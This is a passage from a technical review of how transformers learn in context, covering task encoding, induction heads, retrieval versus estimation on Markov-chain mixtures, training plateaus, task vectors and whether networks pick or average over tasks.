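The later layers therefore use the information at layer 5, and they distinguish only as many cases as there are clusters. Exchanging the averages of three groups did no harm while the groups shared a cluster, but it made the model apply the wrong regression once they had separated.

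The test also indicates that the clusters encode the group. The regression weights average zero, so averaging over many sequences should cancel most of the information about particular weights and leave the information about the group. A patch from the right group lowered the error, so the model must still have been estimating the four weights from the examples. In this mixture, the late drops in the loss come from the model learning to select the group, which improves an estimation method that already worked but was less efficient.

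### Which comes first?

Han and colleagues call the separation of tasks "task encoding" and the use of a method suited to each task "task decoding". They conclude that the two emerge together and depend on each other. We would expect this from the product argument, because a code for the group is useless until later layers respond to it, and those layers can't learn to respond before the code exists.

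But changes that appear together can begin at different times. The patching tests cover only two points in training, and at both, encoding and decoding were already in place for at least one group. A more direct test would copy trained early layers into a new model, train the rest, and then do the reverse, much as Gopalani and Hu did with attention and the MLP.

Language models can encode information before they can use it in their output. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined Pythia checkpoints on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter model gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When they decoded the same hidden state with the output map from the end of training, "are" had the higher probability. The state already contained the subject's number, but the earlier output map could not yet express it. In small models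 trained from scratch, raising the learning rate for the output map alone closed this gap sooner. However, their experiment concerns grammar, and the model did not have to infer a task from examples.

### Three circuits in turn

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a different order. Its data contain three tasks. Each task assigns one of 32 labels to each of 64 classes of item. A sequence shows four labelled items and then a query whose class may not be among them, so copying a label is not enough and the model has to infer which task is active. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier.

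Accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention pattern changed at each of them:

1. At 30–40%, the query attended only to itself. The model had stored the three possible answers for each class but could not tell which one applied.
2. At about 75%, the first layer also attended to the labels in the context, but without linking them to their items.
3. At 100%, the first layer combined each label with its item, and the second layer gathered these pairs at the query.

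The last circuit starts with the same step as an induction head. It then collects evidence from all the pairs, while an induction head retrieves one matching label.

It may seem odd that labels help without their items. Suppose there are two tasks, each of which gives every class its own label, and no class appears twice in a sequence. Task A gives the query's class the label 3, and task B gives it the label 7. If a 7 appears in the context, task B can't be active, because under task B only the query's class has that label. With K classes and four examples, the misleading label appears with probability 4/(K − 1), and the model has to guess otherwise, so its accuracy is

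½ + 2/(K − 1)

The formula gives 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. When Minegishi and colleagues restricted models to this circuit, the results closely matched the formula. It also explains why the middle stage disappeared with 128 or 256 classes, where labels alone carry almost no information.

In the main experiment, models restricted to the attention patterns of one stage stopped at that stage's accuracy. Models given the final pattern from the start reached 100% accuracy in a single rise. The middle circuit explains why accuracy improved at the second stage even when the researchers shuffled the labels among the items in a sequence. Large language models also lose little accuracy on some tasks when the labels in their examples are random, and Minegishi and colleagues suggest that these models contain similar circuits.

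This model learned what each task would answer well before it could identify the task. The first plateau resembles the one on the selector task, where the model had learned the possible targets but did not use the selector. Minegishi and colleagues tracked attention but did not measure whether hidden states clustered by task, so a separate representation for each task could have appeared at the second jump, at the third, or gradually between them.

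The visible jumps also depend on the architecture and the data. Accuracy rose in a single phase with 16 or more examples in the context, and it rose smoothly with two or more heads per layer. In a two-head model, one head attended only to the query throughout, while the other passed through the label-only pattern before developing the full circuit. The second head's attention changed sharply even though the accuracy curve had no step, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out sudden changes in parts of the network.

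### Tasks that stay together

A model can solve a mixture of tasks without forming a separate cluster for each one. Han and colleagues trained a model on eight overlapping groups of inputs, four drawn from the first eight inputs and four from the last eight. Around epoch 5, the loss dropped steeply and the hidden states split into two clusters, one for each half of the inputs. The groups within each half stayed mixed and had the same loss curve until training ended.

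Han and colleagues suggest that the model uses one method for inputs that several groups share. They may also have stopped training too soon, since this run lasted 50 epochs and some of the six non-overlapping groups needed about 300 to separate.

A second exception is closer to the mixtures that Kim and colleagues studied. Han and colleagues trained a model on linear, sparse linear, LeakyReLU and quadratic functions. It learned all but the quadratic functions, yet the hidden states of the different families overlapped heavily. Removing any one attention head had little effect, and the heads that did matter were the same for the three learned families. When they removed heads from the model trained on four groups of inputs, they found that different groups depended on different heads. They conclude that one regression algorithm serves all three families, so the model does not need separate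 codes.

The evidence for this exception is weaker than it looks. An appendix to the study describes the families as linear, cubic and sinusoidal, and reports clear clusters in what appear to be the same plots. Kim and colleagues' model also distinguished linear from quadratic functions during the plateau, so its hidden states must have contained information about the family, which heavy overlap in a plot doesn't rule out.

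The order of the training data can determine whether tasks separate. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Four examples in the context showed which symbol to copy. In one condition, 90% of the sequences initially required copying the last symbol, and that share fell steadily to 50%. In the other, the two tasks were equally common throughout.

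All 100 models in the uneven condition learned both tasks, compared with 22 of 100 in the balanced one, where the rest mostly memorised the fixed training set. Bruijns and colleagues then replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average:

| Training order | Accuracy on copying the first symbol | Accuracy on copying the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 2% | 99% |
| Balanced (successful models only) | 52% | 43% |

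The uneven order produced largely separate circuits, and a linear classifier could easily identify the task from the hidden states. The successful balanced models sent both tasks through the same attention layer and represented the task much less distinctly, but still inferred it correctly. Patching the inputs to that layer's keys was enough to switch these models from one task to the other, so the task information was present and controlled where the layer attended.

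### When a single vector holds the task

A task vector requires more than a cluster does, because one hidden state has to carry enough information to replace the examples. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested when small transformers develop one. They averaged the hidden state at an answer over 50 prompts with examples of the same function, then inserted the average into a prompt that contained only a query.

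On linear regression with six weights, a three-layer model given this vector had a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. The vector worked best in the second layer. The model did slightly worse with the vector than with the examples, and a vector from a single prompt was useless.

Yang and colleagues no longer found a task vector, by any of four methods, when they put a separator token between each input and its answer. In models with five or six layers, no single layer held a usable task vector, although these models still learned from examples. A wider model had a weaker task vector on regression but a stronger one on a task with nine rules of the form "multiply by a and add b". Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a regression problem directly from the examples, without first storing its weights in one place.

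Limiting each position's attention to the last few tokens made the task vector more stable, presumably because the model had to pass a summary forward, but it also made predictions slightly worse. Yang and colleagues enforced a task vector during training by adding a loss term that required the hidden state at a chosen layer to work as one. In eight-layer models, this left performance with examples about the same, and it raised the vector's performance from near chance to about the level of ordinary prompts when they chose a middle or late layer.

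Transformers can therefore solve these problems without a compact task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly finds that, in linear transformers, task vectors don't reduce the loss on complete prompts. They help if training randomly drops tokens, because they act as a backup copy of the lost examples.

### Gradual separation in language models

Han and colleagues looked for the same changes in OLMo-7B, an open language model, at checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 500,000. They used 12 tasks with four examples each. In six tasks, the model had to find the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other six, it had to apply a hidden logical operation, such as AND, to two binary numbers. Task decodability and accuracy rose together, but gradually, without the sudden jumps seen in the small model. The curves average over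 tasks, which could hide sharper changes in individual tasks.

Fine-tuning experiments on another model, Llama-3.1 8B, give a better idea of how much encoding matters.

| Change | Word types: decodability | Word types: accuracy | Logic: decodability | Logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 26% | 0.43 | 26% |
| Train first ten layers | 0.95 | 69% | 0.85 | 90% |
| Train last ten layers | 0.68 | 34% | 0.43 | 66% |
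| Name the task in the prompt | 0.97 | 34% | 0.90 | 57% |

Training the early layers improved both decodability and accuracy more than training the late layers did, as one would expect if poor encoding limited the model's performance. But training the last ten layers raised accuracy on logic by 40 points without changing decodability, which Han and colleagues measured in an earlier layer. Naming the task in the prompt made it almost perfectly decodable, while accuracy on word types stayed low. Some of that decodability may come from the extra words in the prompt. Even so, these models also had trouble carrying out tasks they could identify.

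Other checkpoints suggest that copying develops before more abstract uses of the context. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 7B already copied repeated labels at its first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens. It could not yet retrieve a label based on the query's class, but it could by 630 billion tokens. A one-billion-parameter model never learned to retrieve labels this way.

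*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found a similar order in seven Pythia models. It tracked induction heads and "function-vector heads", whose average output on a task can restore the right answer when the labels in the prompt are shuffled. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them had started as strong induction heads, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

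The later function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for following examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, while removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. This is compatible with the earlier results of Olsson and colleagues, because they measured how much a long preceding text helps a model predict the next token, and induction heads usually mattered more on that measure.

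Trained language models represent familiar tasks in a well-organised way, and Yan and colleagues found that hidden states move towards a fixed point for each task as examples accumulate. However, it is uncertain whether this process starts at step 16,000, because Yin and Steinhardt had only eight checkpoints, and their score for a function-vector head rises only if later layers can turn its output into the right answer. The heads may have begun to encode the task earlier, before the rest of the model could use it.

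## Does the sudden drop come from recognising stored tasks or from estimating statistics?

A model trained on a fixed list of tasks can lower its loss by recognising a stored task (retrieval) or by working from the examples alone (estimation). Mixtures of Markov chains help distinguish the two, because researchers can calculate exactly what each method would predict and compare this with the model's output.

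A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. For example, suppose two climates have only sunny and rainy days. Tomorrow's weather is the same as today's 90% of the time in the settled climate, but only 10% of the time in the changeable one. Each climate is a Markov chain with two states. Half of all days are sunny in both, so you can't tell the climates apart by counting sunny days, but you can by counting how often the weather changes.

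### Four ways to make a forecast

Suppose a week brings five days of rain and then two days of sun. A forecaster can count single days (one-point statistics) or pairs of successive days (two-point statistics). With either count, the forecaster can estimate the probabilities directly or try to recognise one of the two known climates. The four combinations give very different forecasts for the eighth day:

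| Method | What it counts | What it does with the counts | Chance of sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point estimation | Single days | Predicts their frequency | 33% |
| Two-point estimation | Pairs of days | Predicts what followed earlier sunny days | 67% |
| One-point retrieval | Single days | Weighs the known climates | 50% |
| Two-point retrieval | Pairs of days | Weighs the known climates | 90% |

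Both estimates add one to every count, which prevents extreme forecasts from a few days of data. Two of the seven days were sunny, so one-point estimation gives (2 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 1/3. We know the next day's weather for only one sunny day, and it was also sunny, so two-point estimation gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. The two climates are equally likely under one-point retrieval, which averages their forecasts of 90% and 10% to get 50%. The weather repeated five times and changed once during the week, which is 6,561 times as likely in the settled climate as in the other, so two-point retrieval forecasts 90%.

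Retrieval needs little data if the right chain is among those stored. *A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning* finds that, when few chains are stored, retrieval error falls exponentially as the context gets longer.

### A sudden drop with nothing to recognise

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a new random chain, usually with two or three states, so the models had no list of chains to store. Their loss fell quickly to the level of one-point estimation, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped almost to the best possible value. At this second drop, the models formed a statistical induction head, which performs two-point estimation by attending to all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging them.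 A model can therefore go through a long plateau and a sudden drop without recognising any stored task.

The one-point stage seems to delay the drop. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which the frequencies of single states carry no information, the models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In Reddy's lookup task, by contrast, the partial solution supplied the training signal that the attention layers needed.

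In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) fixed a list of between 4 and 2,048 chains before training, so the model could store them. A weighted average of the four methods reproduced the model's output almost perfectly. The model relied on retrieval when the list was short and on estimation when it was long. At intermediate lengths, two-point estimation appeared first and then slowly gave way to retrieval. This shift made predictions worse on chains outside the list.

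Their results also show that a model can change its method without a visible change in the training loss. In one model with 128 chains, two-point estimation emerged late in training. Predictions on the training chains improved only slightly, while those on new chains changed much more.

### The order of methods during training

Gibson, Cui and Reddy used the same kind of data to find the circuits behind the four methods and explain which ones a model learns. They drew K chains over ten states, with random transition probabilities, and kept them fixed throughout training. Each training sequence came from one of these chains and had up to 256 states. The transformer had 64-dimensional hidden states and two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP.

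To find out which method the model is using, Gibson and colleagues compare its output with all four predictors. Half of this comparison uses sequences from the K stored chains and half uses sequences from new chains, because retrieval and estimation can agree closely on familiar ones. The number of stored chains determines the order in which the methods appear:

| Stored chains | Methods in order of appearance |
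|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | One-point estimation, one-point retrieval, two-point retrieval |
| About 94 to 7,000 | One-point estimation, two-point estimation, two-point retrieval |
| More than about 7,000 | One-point estimation, two-point estimation |

The upper limit of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because the main runs had at most 1,024 chains. Within each range, the boundaries between methods also depend on how long the models were trained, and some models had only begun to move to the last method in their row when training stopped.

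Two-point retrieval comes last because it has the lowest loss but is hard to learn. With 128 chains, an ideal version nears its best performance after about 100 states. One-point retrieval needs about 1,000, and two-point estimation needs about 10,000 to match two-point retrieval. A model that estimates can therefore still improve on sequences of 256 states by storing the chains.

### Which of these changes is sudden?

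The sharpest change is from one-point to two-point estimation. With many chains, the loss stays near the one-point level and then falls steeply to the two-point level as the induction head forms. The time this takes does not depend on K, as long as K is above the first threshold.

Retrieval, by contrast, develops without a long plateau when there are few chains. The loss falls quickly, flattens briefly near the level of one-point retrieval, and then continues down to the level of two-point retrieval. Gibson and colleagues describe the move from one-point to two-point retrieval as gradual, but they do not measure how sharp the first move into retrieval is.

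The later change from two-point estimation to two-point retrieval is also slow. One reason is that the model can store some chains without the others, and each additional chain it stores lowers the average loss a little. An induction head, by contrast, is of little use until both of its layers work. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorised once the model predicted its sequences better than two-point estimation could. The share of memorised chains rose along an S-shaped curve, and with more than about 256 chains it levelled off before reaching 100%.

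In this mixture, then, the sudden drop after a long plateau comes from estimating statistics. Retrieval isn't always gradual, though. In the three-task experiment of Minegishi and colleagues, accuracy jumped when the model learned to identify the active task from context. The Markov chains also provide a useful intermediate step, since even single-state frequencies contain some evidence about which chain is active.

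### Two ways to use pairs

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time. They replaced the vector passing along a connection with its average over many sequences and measured how much the output changed. They then cut all the apparently unimportant connections together to check that the remaining circuit still worked.

| Method | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Source of the answer |
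|---|---|---|---|
| One-point estimation | Averages all states | Not needed | The average itself |
| One-point retrieval | Averages all states | Minor role | A stored chain that fits the average |
| Two-point estimation | Fetches the previous state | Finds what followed the current state earlier | The states it finds |
| Two-point retrieval | Fetches the previous state | Averages information about all pairs | A stored chain that fits the average |

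The two-point methods share a first step, after which each position holds a state and the one before it. In the induction head, the second layer then reads only the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

The retrieval circuit uses the whole sequence. Its first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

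φ = (1/n) × Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The result φ is a task vector, similar to those in the regression models. The second MLP combines φ with the current state and outputs the transition probabilities of the matching stored chain. Gibson and colleagues call this sequence an encoder-pool-decoder circuit.

The encoding has to be nonlinear. If λ were the sum of one vector for the previous state and another for the current one, its average would depend only on how often each state occurs. The sequences A A A A B B B B and A B A B A B A B would then have almost the same task vector, although one mostly repeats states and the other always switches. The first MLP can give the pair A B its own code, which attention alone can't do. This explains why two-point retrieval requires MLPs, while an induction head doesn't.

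Gibson and colleagues used patching to test whether the model uses φ to select a chain. They ran a model with 128 stored chains on a sequence from chain A, saved the output of the second attention layer, and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from chain B. The model then predicted the next state from the current state in the B sequence, but with A's transition probabilities. The reverse swap also worked, as did a similar swap in the one-point retrieval circuit. The later layers therefore get the choice of chain from this vector and the current state by another route.

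Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information the task vector φ contained about the active chain. During training, this rose towards 5 bits, the amount needed to identify one of 32 equally likely chains (log₂ 32 = 5). Their estimate treats φ as normally distributed for each chain. They leave out the result for 64 chains, where the estimate fell late in training. The method probably caused this fall.

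To find out what information φ carried, they trained linear decoders to read either the chain's identity or the frequencies of the pairs from it. In models with few enough chains for their width, φ carried more information about identity than a vector optimised to represent pair frequencies would. It never carried more information about pair frequencies than a vector optimised for identity would. The model was therefore discarding details of the sequence that did not help it recognise the chain.

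The circuit's connections are less certain than the role of the task vector. Patching still worked in models with 64 and 128 chains, but the traced circuit alone did not reproduce the output well, and restoring its performance required many more connections.

### Why the plateau leads to an induction head

To explain the sharp drop, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model they could analyse. They removed the MLPs and drew chains from an unlimited supply, which leaves nothing to memorise. All ten states are then statistically alike, so each weight matrix reduces to a single number, much as in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues. Two numbers account for most of the change:

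- δ is the strength of the first layer's preference for the previous state.
- β is the strength of the second layer's preference for positions where the first layer has picked up the current state.

When both are zero, attention is uniform and the model outputs the frequencies of single states. When both are large, the model is an induction head. Near zero, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ one-point loss − (I ln N / 3N) × β(1 + δ) − (F / 3N) × δ

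where N is the sequence length, and I and F are positive constants that depend on how the chains are drawn.

A rougher calculation, which replaces every count with its average, leaves only a term in the product βδ. The plateau would then be a saddle like the one in the two-weight example, and the loss would fall equally well if β and δ were both negative. The more careful calculation adds two small terms, one proportional to β and one to δ. The plateau is therefore only close to a saddle, because these terms tilt the surface slightly and make β and δ drift in the right direction from the start.

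δ drifts because some states tend to repeat. With ten states, the chance of being in the same state two steps later is 10.8% on average, not 10%. The state before the current one is therefore a weak clue to the next state, so the first layer benefits slightly from attending to the previous position. The finished induction head does not use this clue.

The weather example helps explain the drift in β. Initially, the first layer gives each day the average of all the weather up to that day. If sun often follows rain, the averages on sunny days contain slightly more rain than usual, because it has often just rained. So when today is rainy, a second layer that gives more weight to days whose averages contain more rain will favour sun, which is the right forecast. The excess rain in the average on day i is only about 1/i, but it adds up to about ln N over the sequence.

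Both numbers initially grow at a nearly constant rate, with β ahead of δ, the same order as in the lookup task of Muşat and colleagues. Once both are around 1, the softmax rapidly concentrates attention and the loss drops sharply.

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by redrawing the second-to-last state of every sequence after generating it. This removed the clue that drives δ but preserved the longer-range statistics that drive β. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to training time t. Without its own drift, δ could grow only through its link with β, and it grew as t² instead of t. The induction head still formed, so the drift in β was enough to end the plateau in the simplified model.

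### How long the plateau lasts

The theory also predicts how long the plateau lasts. If the model predicts only the state after a sequence of fixed length N, β has to grow by a fixed amount at a rate proportional to ln N/N, so the plateau's duration is proportional to N/ln N. If the model predicts every state along the way, as language models do, the gradient is an average over short and long contexts, and the duration is proportional to N/(ln N)². Increasing N from 256 to 1,024 should then make the plateau 2.6 times as long, compared with 3.2 times for a model that makes only the final prediction.

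These waits grow much more slowly than the N² law for looking up one pair among N, presumably because a longer Markov sequence contains more transitions from the current state, whereas a lookup sequence contains only one relevant pair however long it is.

Simulations of the simplified model followed the predicted law for fixed lengths. A fuller transformer with learned embeddings, separate query, key and value matrices, and an output MLP also followed it. This transformer followed both laws when it was trained with plain SGD and encoded distance as a learned addition to the attention scores.

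The law depends on these choices. With AdamW, the wait hardly changed with N in models that predicted every state. Gibson and colleagues explain that AdamW's scaling of the gradient cancels the effect of N. The law also failed with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. With small starting weights, β and δ no longer followed the simple growth laws.

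The main transformer used both AdamW and rotary encoding. The theory plausibly explains why its plateau ends when an induction head forms and why the drop is steep, but it does not predict how long the plateau lasts.

### A race between circuits near 94 chains

With fewer than about 94 chains, the model learns retrieval without first forming an induction head. Gibson and colleagues found this threshold by measuring the share of second-layer attention that goes to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. They counted a model as having an induction head if this share exceeded 0.45 at any time in the first 10,000 steps.

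Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on the random seed. In 64 runs on the same 94 chains with different seeds, some models formed an induction head early, others still had none after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race, an idea that also underlies *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024). Suppose the model's output is a mixture of two developing circuits:

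output = θ × estimation + (1 − θ) × retrieval

Training raises θ when estimation gives the right state a higher probability than retrieval does. The gradient to each circuit is also multiplied by that circuit's share of the output. A circuit that gets ahead early therefore receives more training than the other, even if the other would eventually have had a lower loss. An induction head takes about as long to form with 100 chains as with 1,000, but storing more chains takes longer. Near 94 chains, the two circuits form about equally fast.

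Two interventions moved the threshold in the direction this explanation predicts. Gibson and colleagues first slowed the induction head by reducing the gradient to the first layer's attention on the previous state to a tenth of its usual size. This roughly doubled the threshold, with the same architecture and data. They then sped up retrieval by giving the second MLP the identity of the active chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold.

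Reducing the gradient tests whether speed affects the threshold more cleanly than supplying the chain's identity does. Supplying the identity makes retrieval faster but also more accurate, because the model no longer has to recognise the chain from the context. A higher threshold could then reflect the lower loss that retrieval can reach. Accuracy is a competing explanation for the threshold because, as the number of chains grows, the best possible loss of one-point retrieval rises above that of two-point estimation. Reducing the gradient leaves both of these losses unchanged and still moves the threshold, so speed must play a part.

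The threshold also depends on the size of the model. When Park and colleagues made the model's hidden states four times as wide, two-point estimation appeared only with 16 times as many chains. They suggest that larger models learn retrieval faster because they have more parameters to store the chains.

### Why estimation later gives way

A race explains which circuit forms first, but above 94 chains the early winner can still lose later. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Estimation is a short procedure that works for any task, while retrieval requires a description of every stored task. They write the logarithm of the odds of retrieval against estimation as

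log odds = c × t^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

Here t is the number of training steps, ΔL is the amount by which retrieval lowers the loss, and ΔC is the penalty for retrieval's extra complexity. The constants c and α depend on the model and the problem. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, and the model relies mainly on estimation. As t grows, the advantage accumulates until it exceeds the penalty. When the odds of retrieval and estimation are nearly equal, a small change in training time or in the number of tasks changes the model's behaviour considerably.

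Wurgaft and colleagues measured each method's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. They fitted three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs and could then predict the outputs of other models very accurately, explaining 97% of the variation on linear regression. They also tested the formula on classification and on drawing balls from urns, though not on Markov chains. The formula correctly predicted that the time until retrieval takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

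The formula assumes that retrieval and estimation are the only serious candidates, so it does not cover the plateau before either has developed. It also does not describe circuits, so if slowing the gradient to one attention layer changes which method a model learns, as it did with the Markov chains, the change can appear only in the formula's fitted constants.

When retrieval takes over depends on how the tasks are distributed as well as how many there are. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on 256 fixed regression tasks and varied the tasks' kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. All the models first approached the estimating solution. The kurtosis determined when they began to memorise the tasks, and a model trained on tasks with zero kurtosis kept estimating until training ended.

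### A limit on storage near 7,000 chains

Gibson and colleagues propose that with enough chains, a model never returns to retrieval. They can't observe this directly, because a model that has not switched by the end of a run might still do so later. They therefore measured the time from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below the best loss of two-point estimation, which is impossible without memorising chains. This time grew approximately as

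1/(7,000 − K)²

so halving the distance to 7,000 makes the wait about four times as long. A second estimate comes from the share of chains that models eventually memorise. It falls steadily once K exceeds about 256, and a straight line through the results reaches zero near 5,000. The two estimates agree roughly, but both are extrapolations.

A limit of about this size is plausible for such a small network. Each chain has 90 independent transition probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the transformer has about 91,000 weights. The network could store the chains approximately with fewer weights, but with enough chains the errors must outweigh the advantage of recognising the chain.

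To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model with just the parts of the retrieval circuit. An encoder MLP encodes pairs of states, the model averages the codes into a task vector, and a decoder MLP turns this vector and the current state into a prediction. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed the number of chains at which retrieval stopped being worthwhile. Removing a layer from the decoder cut this number by a factor of ten. Enlarging the task vector raised the number, roughly exponentially at first. Recognising a chain therefore seems easier than storing the predictions for each chain.

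In the small model, a task vector can also be used for estimation. A task vector with about 100 entries can hold all the transition probabilities between ten states. When Gibson and colleagues trained a model of this size on a very large number of chains, it came close to ideal two-point estimation on new chains, although it had no induction head. When trained on few chains, the same model tended to use retrieval and did poorly on new ones. Finding a task vector in a network is therefore not enough to show that the network recognises stored tasks. Distinguishing recognition from estimation requires a test on tasks outside the training list.

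## Does the trained network pick one task or weigh several?

A network that recognises stored tasks could use only the most probable task's prediction, or it could average the predictions of all the tasks, giving each a weight. The best possible predictor averages, and weights each task by its posterior, which is the task's probability given the context. The abrupt drop in the loss does not show that trained networks pick one task, because the drop happens over thousands of training steps, while picking or averaging happens within a single prompt.

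### Three meanings of "discrete"

A change can be discrete in three ways, each of which can occur without the others. An ability can appear within relatively few training steps, a trained model's behaviour can switch after a few more examples in the context, and the hidden state can represent one task at a time, never a blend.

The statistical induction head, for example, appears suddenly in training, yet it averages over every state that followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence. Conversely, a network could gradually learn to pick, if training slowly sharpens a head's attention so that it shifts from averaging several candidates to copying one.

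A network's behaviour can switch abruptly as examples are added to the context, even if its hidden state weighs several tasks rather than picking one. Suppose the odds against a task start at a million to one and each example multiplies the odds in its favour by four. The task's posterior probability is 6% after eight examples, 51% after ten and 94% after twelve. The behaviour switches within about four examples, although each example raises the log odds by the same amount.

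### Two rules that always disagree

Suppose two equally common rules give different answers to every query. Each example follows the active rule with probability 0.8 and otherwise shows the other rule's answer. The odds that a given rule is active depend only on its lead, which is the number of examples that match it minus the number that match the other rule. Each increase of one in the lead multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

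With a lead of one, the favoured rule has a posterior of 0.8. A network that averages the rules gives the favoured rule's answer a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network that picks one rule treats the favoured rule as certain and gives the same answer a probability of 0.80.

| Lead | Posterior of the favoured rule | Its answer, by averaging | Its answer, by picking | Extra loss from picking (nats) |
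|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 | 0.80 | 0.0003 |

The lead grows by 0.6 per example on average, so it typically reaches three after five examples. Beyond that, picking one task and averaging over several produce nearly the same outputs, so training barely favors averaging, and we can't use long contexts to determine which method the network uses.

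A network that picks one task can also appear to change gradually. Most of the examples favour the active rule in 80% of prompts after one example, 90% after three and 94% after five, so a curve averaged over prompts rises smoothly even if every hidden state holds only one rule.

In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers trained on regression average over the possible tasks or pick one. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences generated from a fixed set of 20-dimensional weight vectors. They measured how far the transformers' predictions were from the weighted average of the vectors' predictions and from the prediction of the single vector that best fitted the examples. In every setting they simulated, the transformer was closer to the weighted average.

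This comparison is informative only for the first few examples. Two of the weight vectors typically give answers about six units apart, while the noise is about one unit, so a handful of examples is usually enough to identify the active vector. In a similar experiment with several types of task, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that uncertainty about the type essentially disappeared after three or four examples.

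Researchers can describe the same behaviour as selection or as averaging, partly because both accounts predict the same output when a prompt clearly belongs to one type of task. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) trained a transformer on prompts, half of which contained a teaching sequence, a set of examples chosen to identify the hidden rule. The transformer was near-optimal with and without the sequence, and the study concluded that it had learned two algorithms and used the better one for each prompt. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) argues that a transformer needs no separate selection step to solve a mixture of tasks, because this ability follows from Bayesian prediction.

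The term "task selection" adds to the confusion. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses it to name a theorem that the posterior concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate. A network that always averages over tasks, weighted by their posterior probability, would behave the same way.

### A sudden switch in a language model

Language models can change their behaviour abruptly as a prompt gets longer. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example questions with the answers a particular persona, such as a narcissist, would give. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers changed slowly at first, then shifted rapidly towards the persona's and levelled off.

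Bigelow and colleagues explain the curve with a belief that changes smoothly. The log odds of the persona start low and rise in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α reduces the effect of later ones. Steering, which adds a fixed direction to the hidden states, shifts the log odds in proportion to its strength and so moves the point at which the behaviour switches. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

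The fit shows that the model can switch suddenly without a discrete internal step, but it doesn't rule one out. If the model switched completely on each prompt, but after a different number of examples each time, the average across prompts could have a similar shape. Settling this requires looking at the hidden states.

### Hidden states between tasks

Yan and colleagues did this in small transformers, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. In their basic experiments, three dice, three sets of regression weights or three Markov chains generated all the sequences. They define the task vector of task k as

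θₖ = limit of (average hidden state under task k − average hidden state over all tasks)

as the context grows. They estimate it from late positions in 1,024 sequences per task, where the context leaves little doubt about which task is active. They then write the hidden state at position t as

hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σ βₖθₖ + code for the current token

where μₜ is the average state at that position and the weights βₖ are non-negative and sum to one. The three task vectors form the corners of a triangle. A picking network would keep its states at the corners, while an averaging network would place them inside the triangle, at the point where each weight equals the task's posterior.

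This description fitted most layers and positions well. At the last position, in the layers reported, the task and the current token together explained at least 97.5% of the variation for dice, 92.9% for Markov chains and 91.6% for regression. The blend of task vectors fitted less well in the last two layers of the Markov model, where it explained 60% and 52% of the variation. In those layers, the state mostly encodes the prediction for the next token.

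For a middle layer of the Markov model, Yan and colleagues compared the task vectors with random vectors of the same length:

| Measure | Task vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in hidden states explained | 90% | 58% |
| Largest weight and highest posterior agree | 100% | 72% |
| Variation in the posterior explained by the weights | 98% | 16% |
| Average distance between weights and posterior | 0.11 | 0.61 |

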